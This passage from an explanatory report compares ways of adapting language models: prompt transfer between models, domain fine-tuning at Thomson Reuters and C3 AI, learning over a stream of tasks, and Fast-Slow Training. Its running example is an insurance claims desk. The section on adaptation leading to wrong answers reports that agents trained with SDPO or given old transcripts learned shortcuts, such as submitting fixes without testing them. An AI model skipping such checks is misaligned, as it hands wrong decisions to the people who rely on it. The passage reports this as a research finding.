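The moved prompts kept 74% of the average gain in the first experiment and 80% in the second. They did well on the two document-search tasks, perhaps because those prompts mostly explain how to search, which helps any model. They lost most of their benefit on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 questions, so the exact losses are uncertain.

The best prompt for one model may not be the best for another. On the privacy test PUPA, GEPA's prompt scored slightly higher than ReAPO's on GPT-4.1 Mini, but on Qwen3.5-9B, ReAPO's prompt scored 95.9% and GEPA's 90.5%. Dumitrescu and colleagues found that ReAPO's prompt contained a strict rule against sending private details, which Qwen followed more reliably than GPT-4.1 Mini did. An insurer that tested several prompts on its old model should therefore keep the lower-scoring ones and retest them on the new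 model.

### Searching on a cheap model

Oved and colleagues searched for prompts on a cheaper model to use on a more expensive one. In 12 of their 48 comparisons, these prompts did worse than prompts found by searching on the more expensive model itself, and the largest relative shortfall was 6.1%.

The model that revises a prompt has a large effect on how well the prompt transfers to another model. On the instruction-following test IFBench, the researchers ran the search on GPT-4.1 nano, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 revising the prompts. Nano scored 41.2% with Haiku's revisions and 40.2% with Sonnet's. When Haiku did the task with the same prompts, it scored 39.5% with its own revisions and 54.6% with Sonnet's. The nano scores did not predict this difference, so the desk has to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

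Sometimes the original prompt outperforms the optimised ones. On IFBench with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the original scored 73.1%, compared with 71.2% for a prompt optimised on that model and 69.7% for one optimised on the cheap model. The cheap model also has to succeed occasionally, because otherwise every candidate prompt scores about zero and the search cannot rank them.

Oved and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts became much less effective when moved between models of similar ability. The ReAPO experiment is a partial counterexample, since GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3.5-9B perform fairly similarly on several of the tasks. Moving to a stronger model may be safer than moving to a competitor's equivalent, but both moves still require testing.

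### Thomson Reuters

For The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026), Lorica interviewed Joel Hron, chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax software. By Lorica's account, the company began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA tuning, which improved the target tasks but made other abilities worse. Too high a learning rate can cause the same problem with full fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence against LoRA itself.

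The company was especially worried about instruction following. Kardos-Nyheim, a senior director in its research team, cites a study that found this was the main ability models lost in specialised fine-tuning. A lawyer needs answers in the right format, for the right jurisdiction and in the firm's house style, so a model that knows more law but ignores instructions about these may not save any time.

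For Thomson, the team started from Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5-397B that a joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London had retrained to change its values. It then trained the model further on legal, news and other text and used RL on research tasks, updating all the weights instead of using adapters. Chen and colleagues report these scores from the company's own tests:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
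|---|---|---|
| Law, average of ten tests | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| Tax, average of two tests | 81.9% | 85.1% |
| Instruction following | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Long context | 53.0% | 75.3% |
| Factuality | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| Coding | 43.9% | 39.9% |

They describe forgetting as almost completely eliminated. The average over nine general abilities rose from 73.5% to 76.7%, but most of the gain came from long context. Without long context, the average rose from 76.0% to 76.9%, and coding fell by four points. That is still a good result for such extensive training.

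The final training run cost under $450,000, while the whole effort cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments. Hron told Lorica that Thomson accounts for 5% to 10% of model use in CoCounsel, mainly for reviewing large sets of documents. Commercial models and smaller models account for the rest.

CoCounsel may have gained more from a rebuild of its agent and tools than from the training of Thomson. In *Thomson 1*, an interview by Bronsdon (2026), Hron says the assistant's score on an internal set of legal tasks rose from about 25% to over 70% after the rebuild, which he treats as separate from the later work on the model. The tests differ, so this gain is not directly comparable with the five points that training added in law.

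One of the company's main claims for Thomson, reported by Kardos-Nyheim, is that 83% of the statements in the model's research reports held up when checked against their cited sources, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading closed models. But Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's own legal collections, while the other models searched the open web, so better sources could explain much of the difference.

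### C3 AI

C3 AI's software uses a proprietary programming framework, the Type System, which does not appear in public training data. According to Lorica's summary of the company's account, models that could only retrieve documents about the framework passed 11% of an internal coding test. Frontier models with agents and tools passed about 60%, but each response took around two minutes.

C3 AI now trains its own model, Narwhal, for documentation, customer support and coding in its framework. Lorica concludes that the earlier models had access to the information but had not learned how the system worked. Even so, agents and tools raised the pass rate by about 49 points without changing the weights. The remaining reasons to train a model were that 40% of tasks still failed and that the two-minute wait is long for a programmer who is in the middle of coding.

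## Combining weight updates with in-context adaptation

Thomson Reuters changed both the weights of its model and the agent around it, but in separate projects. A developer can also design the two changes to work together. One way is to train the model on prompts that contain demonstrations, so that it gets better at using demonstrations. Another is to alternate between updating the prompt and updating the weights. A third is to train what the model learned in context into its weights, which shortens later prompts.

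### Training a model to use its context

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the claims model reads one settled file and learns to produce the right decision. A fine-tuned in-context learner first reads several other settled files with their decisions. Its loss is

L(θ) = −log π(y | D, x; θ)

where x is the new file, y is the right decision and D is the set of demonstrations. The training program draws a different D for each example, so the model can't rely on one fixed set and benefits from reading whichever cases it gets. After training, the desk can put recent cases in D and replace them without retraining.

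Adding eight demonstrations of 2,000 tokens each lengthens a training example from 2,000 tokens to 18,000. One pass over the desk's files then takes about nine times as much compute, and the model still has to process demonstrations for every decision after training.

Two results described earlier suggest that such training can help. The tabular model trained on prompts full of examples gained more from extra examples than general models did, and a model trained with GRPO solved more of the Two Body Problem puzzles when the skill bank was in the prompt.

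### Learning from a stream of tasks

In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues, a team from Apple and UC San Diego, compared context, weights and both on agents that keep learning while they work. Each agent goes through a series of tasks in one environment, so that knowledge from earlier tasks can help with later ones. There were 109 tasks in four environments:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** 22 bug reports for xarray, a Python library.
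- **AppWorld:** 21 tasks that mainly involve organising and reading files.
- **ScienceWorld:** 22 measurements of temperatures or melting points in a simulated laboratory.
- **BIRD-Critic:** 44 faulty queries to a financial database, written in the query language SQL.

The model, Qwen3.5-9B, makes 16 attempts at each new task, adapts, makes 16 more attempts at the same task, and adapts again before moving on. Only the first 16 attempts count towards its score, so the score measures how much earlier tasks help with a new one. The researchers repeated every experiment with five random task orders.

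The in-context method puts transcripts of past attempts, with their feedback, into the prompt, up to about 76,000 tokens. The four policies tested for managing this space differ in two ways. They keep either the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, or at most one successful attempt per task. When the space is full, they either drop the oldest transcripts or stop adding new ones.

The weight updates use either GRPO or SDPO to train a rank-32 LoRA adapter that carries over from task to task. SDPO is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the model that is given a successful attempt at the same task or the feedback on a failed one.

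The table shows success rates. All the rows with context use the policy that keeps successful attempts and stops adding them when the context is full. This policy had the highest average success rate without weight updates.

| Method | SWE-bench | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD-Critic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
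| GRPO only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone gained 20.6 points on average, compared with 8.2 for GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to this policy gained another 2.2 points, although it lowered the score on AppWorld. The effect of a weight update also depended on the policy:

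| Transcripts kept | When the space is full | Context only | With SDPO | With GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of every round | Drop the oldest | 46.3% | 44.9% | 47.4% |
| Successes only | Drop the oldest | 47.9% | 49.0% | 50.3% |
| Best of every round | Stop adding | 43.5% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Successes only | Stop adding | 49.4% | 48.2% | 51.6% |

GRPO helped the weakest policy most, improving its score in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. It improved the score of each of the other three policies in 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations, so those gains are less certain.

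The small number of updates may have limited GRPO. It made eight updates per task, or fewer than 180 over a 22-task stream, all at a single learning rate. On BIRD-Critic, which had twice as many tasks, GRPO alone slightly outperformed every in-context policy. A longer stream or a better-tuned learning rate could also narrow the gap between GRPO and the in-context policies on other benchmarks.

The agents in the experiment also got far more practice than most live systems would. Even the in-context agents made 32 graded attempts at each task. The claims desk can repeat a case that many times only by replaying settled files, because it decides each live claim once.

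### When adaptation leads to more wrong answers

An attempt can fail because the agent submits a wrong answer or because it runs out of time. The difference matters at the claims desk, where an unfinished file can go to an adjuster but a wrong decision may reach the customer.

SDPO on its own led to more wrong submissions on AppWorld, where success fell by 12.9 points. Adding it to the policy that keeps the best attempt of every round and stops when full also reduced success. On SWE-bench, the agents finished more often but submitted more wrong answers, and success fell from 35.6% to 33.7%. On AppWorld, wrong submissions rose and success fell from 62.6% to 59.0%.

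Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that SDPO's teacher may encourage shortcuts. The teacher has already read a solution or feedback, so it has less need to gather information, and the student learns to match it without having read either. At the desk, a teacher that had read the investigator's report could approve the right decision without checking any dates, and the student might learn to skip the check.

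Old transcripts can have a similar effect without any training. With context alone, wrong submissions became more common on SWE-bench and BIRD-Critic, although successes did too. The agents spent fewer turns looking up things they had seen before, but on BIRD-Critic they increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. With GRPO added, the BIRD-Critic agents had largely resumed this testing by the end of the stream, while agents in the other environments kept their shorter searches and checked more. The researchers did not test whether the extra checks caused the higher scores.

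The trained weights and transcripts also came to depend on each other. In a test on tasks the agents had already seen, one SWE-bench agent solved 43.8% of them with both, 32.1% with only its trained weights and 23.6% with only its transcripts. On AppWorld, agents with the trained weights but no transcripts did worse than the original model.

### Fast-Slow Training

In the stream experiment, the text in the context was a record of past attempts. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, instead alternate between RL and GEPA's prompt search. They call the method Fast-Slow Training (FST), because a prompt can change quickly while the weights change gradually. It works in cycles:

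1. The program sets aside the next six batches of training problems.
2. GEPA searches for better prompts on these problems, using the current version of the model. GPT-5.2 reads the failures and revises the prompts. The search starts from the prompts of the previous cycle and returns four or eight that do well on different problems.
3. The program makes six RL updates on the same batches. It samples eight rollouts for each problem and divides them equally among the prompts.
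4. It compares all eight rewards as one group, much as GRPO does, so good rollouts become more likely whichever prompt produced them.
5. The next cycle begins with the updated model.

Using several prompts can produce a training signal where a single prompt would produce none. Suppose the claims model always pays a staged claim unless its prompt tells it to compare the dates. If all eight rollouts use one prompt without this instruction, they all fail and the group produces no update. If one of eight prompts includes the instruction, its rollout succeeds and gets an advantage of +2.65. On an artificial path-finding puzzle that the model almost never solved, FST began to earn rewards after about 50 steps, while RL alone took about 250.

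The main comparison tests models with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, predicting the output of code (CodeIO), and searching for documents to check a claim (HoVer-hard). Each run's ceiling is the estimated level at which an S-shaped curve fitted to the run flattens.

| | CodeIO | Mathematics | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in steps to reach RL's best score | 3.0 times | 1.4 times | 3.0 times |
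| Fitted ceiling, RL | 43.0% | 46.4% | 17.3% |
| Fitted ceiling, FST | 47.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| Extra rollouts per step for prompt search | 45% | 18% | 48% |
| Change in total rollouts to reach RL's best score | −51% | −16% | −51% |

The fitted ceilings are only estimates. In a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model, RL's best measured score was 21.0%, above its fitted ceiling of 19.9%. FST reached 22.3% in that run.

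FST's savings in time are smaller than its savings in steps. On CodeIO, a step took 329 seconds with FST and 163 with RL, but FST still reached RL's best score in about a third less time. In mathematics, FST would save time only if each step took less than 1.4 times as long as an RL step. Running the prompt search every 12 steps instead of every six cut the CodeIO step to 249 seconds but reduced accuracy slightly. Reusing rollouts from the search helped more, cutting a HoVer-hard step from about 66 seconds to 47. Calls to GPT-5.2 cost under $10 per run.

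### Does the order matter?

A simpler procedure is to optimise the prompt once and then train with that prompt fixed. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests, this scored 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, about the same as RL alone (41.4% and 19.7%). FST scored 43.7% and 22.9%. Giving the single search as many rollouts as FST used for all its searches did not help. During RL, the model apparently learned much of what the prompt had supplied, so the prompt's early advantage disappeared.

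Searching for a prompt after RL works better. On CodeIO, in a separate comparison at an earlier point in training, it raised the RL-trained model's score from 38.1% to 39.3%, while FST scored 43.1%. On HoVer-hard, it raised the score from 16.4% to 19.3%, while FST scored 21.2%. A desk that has already trained a model can therefore get part of FST's gain over RL just by searching for a prompt.

The FST model depends heavily on its prompt. Without it, the model scored 25.1% on CodeIO, well below the RL-trained model. On HoVer-hard, replacing the prompt with one optimised for the base model lowered the FST model's score from 21.2% to 17.9%. An insurer that used this method would have to store each set of weights with its prompt and retest the pair after any edit, which removes some of the convenience of keeping rules in the context.

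### Learning a second task

When FST and RL reached the same score, FST's weights had drifted up to 70% less from the base model, as measured by KL divergence. Tiwari and colleagues argue that smaller drift leaves a model better able to learn new tasks. To test this, they trained models on mathematics or physics with either FST or RL, then trained all of them on HoVer-hard with ordinary RL.

The model that had learned mathematics through RL fell to almost 0% on HoVer-hard within 40 steps and never recovered, while the model trained with FST learned the task about as well as the base model. The difference was much smaller when the models had first been trained on physics. After 400 steps, the RL model scored 19.9% and the FST model scored 24.2%.

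Drift does not explain the mathematics result well. On that task, unlike the others, FST and RL had drifted about equally far at the same score, yet they left models with very different abilities to learn HoVer-hard. The researchers attribute the similar drift to their starting model, which followed instructions poorly.

Another test also points to a cause other than drift. One continuous run switched from HoVer to CodeIO, then to physics, with 200 steps on each. The table shows CodeIO scores at the end of the run.

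| Method | CodeIO |
|---|---|
| RL | 20.4% |
| RL with some earlier tasks mixed in | 19.1% |
| RL with a penalty for drift | 20.2% |
| RL with one prompt search at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| FST | 40.6% |

Penalising drift did not help, although the researchers report only one penalty strength. Optimising the prompt once for each new task recovered most of the loss. All the methods kept their HoVer scores, so forgetting does not explain the difference between them either. A new prompt may have given the model enough early successes to learn from.

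RL's difficulties may also depend on the tasks. In a series of six small puzzles, RL learned all six, though FST ended ahead on three. An insurer adding medical claims to a model for motor claims could start with a prompt search for the medical claims, then test whether ordinary RL makes progress.

### E-SPL

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, also combine weight updates with in-context adaptation, in a method called E-SPL. Each step runs three prompts on ten problems, with five rollouts for each prompt on each problem. E-SPL uses these rollouts both to update the weights and to rank the prompts, so ranking requires no extra rollouts. It keeps a running rating for each prompt, like a chess rating, because scores from different steps are not comparable while the weights keep changing. A fixed copy of the original model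 then revises the best prompt and sometimes combines instructions from several prompts.

| Test | Model | RL only | E-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| BeyondAIME, after training on easier problems | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.8% | 45.1% |
| Answering questions with a search engine | gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 48.6% |

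E-SPL generates three times as many rollouts per problem as a standard run, which generates five. When Zhang and colleagues tripled RL's rollouts per problem, its scores on HMMT and BeyondAIME rose by only 1% in relative terms, so the extra sampling explains little of E-SPL's gain.

Evolving the prompt first and then running RL is a stronger baseline. On AIME 2025, E-SPL scored 60.6% against about 58.1% for this baseline, a relative gain of 4.3%. The test has 30 questions, so the difference is less than one question. Most of the experiments were run only once, although the BeyondAIME gain held up in repeat runs. The results point in the same direction as FST's, but they are weak evidence that alternating between prompt evolution and RL is better than doing them in sequence.

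E-SPL compares each rollout only with others that used the same prompt, whereas FST compares rollouts across prompts. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the same-prompt comparison on CodeIO with two prompts, it did slightly worse than RL alone, but on HoVer-hard the choice of comparison made little difference. The best design probably depends on the task and on how much the prompts differ.

### Moving procedures into weights

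Both methods still need a prompt after training. To remove it, a developer can distil the model with its prompt (the teacher) into the same model without the prompt (the student). Tiwari and colleagues tried this on HoVer, using on-policy distillation with a prompt from FST. The student eventually outperformed the base model with an optimised prompt, but levelled off well below FST.

*From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains procedures into the weights from successful examples, so the agent doesn't have to reread its instructions and history before every action, as most agents do. A LoRA adapter learns the procedure for one family of tasks. The context contains only the goal, the latest observation, the previous step and a short summary of progress called a state block, which a conventional program writes by fixed rules.

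For a claim that takes several steps, the block might read, "Policy terms checked. Repair estimate received. Police report missing. Next step: request the report." The model gets the claim's current status from this block and processes the claim using the adapter, which has been trained to handle such claims.

Training starts with SFT on expert examples and usually continues with a GRPO-style algorithm that also rewards progress on intermediate steps. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, on unseen variants where the benchmark has them. The rows that report success all use the state block.

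| | ALFWorld | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without training | 0.0% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| Success after SFT | 61.7% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| Success after SFT and RL | 89.6% | 76.8% | 66.4% |
| Prompt tokens per turn, untrained agent with full history | 1,320 | 3,093 | 1,938 |
| Prompt tokens per turn, trained agent with state block | 180 | 488 | 496 |

The trained agent used 4 to 7 times fewer prompt tokens per turn than an agent that kept its full history, and 2 to 3 times fewer than one that kept only the latest step. In WebShop, it used 3,353 tokens per task instead of 46,531. At these rates, the compute saved would match the compute used for the SFT stage after roughly 1,000 tasks, and including the RL stage would raise that number by perhaps a quarter. Prompt caching would raise it considerably, because most of a growing history is repeated text. The comparison also favours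 the prompted agent, since it completed only 3.8% of the WebShop tasks.

The savings depend on having good examples and a reliable state block. The WebShop adapter learned from 1,571 expert examples. In a smaller test of SFT alone, success rose from 16% with 25 examples to 57% with 1,000. When GPT-5.4 wrote the reward rules and the program that tracks progress, final success was 65.8% instead of 76.8%. A new type of task also needs a new adapter. The approach therefore suits a claims procedure that stays the same for years better than one that changes every few months.

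### Keeping facts outside the weights

Facts such as addresses and claim histories are harder to train into a model's weights than procedures are. Updating a database replaces an old address, but a model trained on the new address may still sometimes give the old one. Later training can also weaken facts that no longer appear in the training data, so recently trained facts may be more reliable than older ones.

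Missing facts are a problem too. The SFT loss rewards the model for reproducing existing records. Unless the training set also includes questions with no recorded answer, the model isn't trained to recognise them. If an adjuster asks about an earlier claim that a customer never made, the model may invent an amount, whereas a database search would return nothing. The desk could fine-tune the model on the procedure for checking a customer's history and still look up the history itself for each claim.

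### When both routes are worth the trouble

A combined method requires weights the desk can train, a reward or good examples, and a way to keep prompts and weights matched. These requirements are easiest to justify if the desk already plans to use RL. In that case, adding FST increases the rollouts per step, but it can reduce the total number of rollouts and help on files that the model almost never gets right.

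The desk can check whether both parts are useful by testing the original and trained weights, each with the original and the optimised prompt. In Tiwari and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the trained weights accounted for almost all of the rise from 20.0% to 47.2%. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored 11.6% alone, the optimised prompt 10.6% alone and the two together 21.2%. Only the HoVer-hard result would justify maintaining the weights and prompt as a matched pair.

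With a few dozen tasks, it is sensible to start with context alone. It provided most of the gain in the stream experiment, and on AppWorld the best policy did better without GRPO. If the remaining errors come from skipped checks, the desk can first have its software require them, for example by rejecting any decision made before the model has compared the dates. Training becomes more attractive if the model makes the checks but still draws the wrong conclusions.
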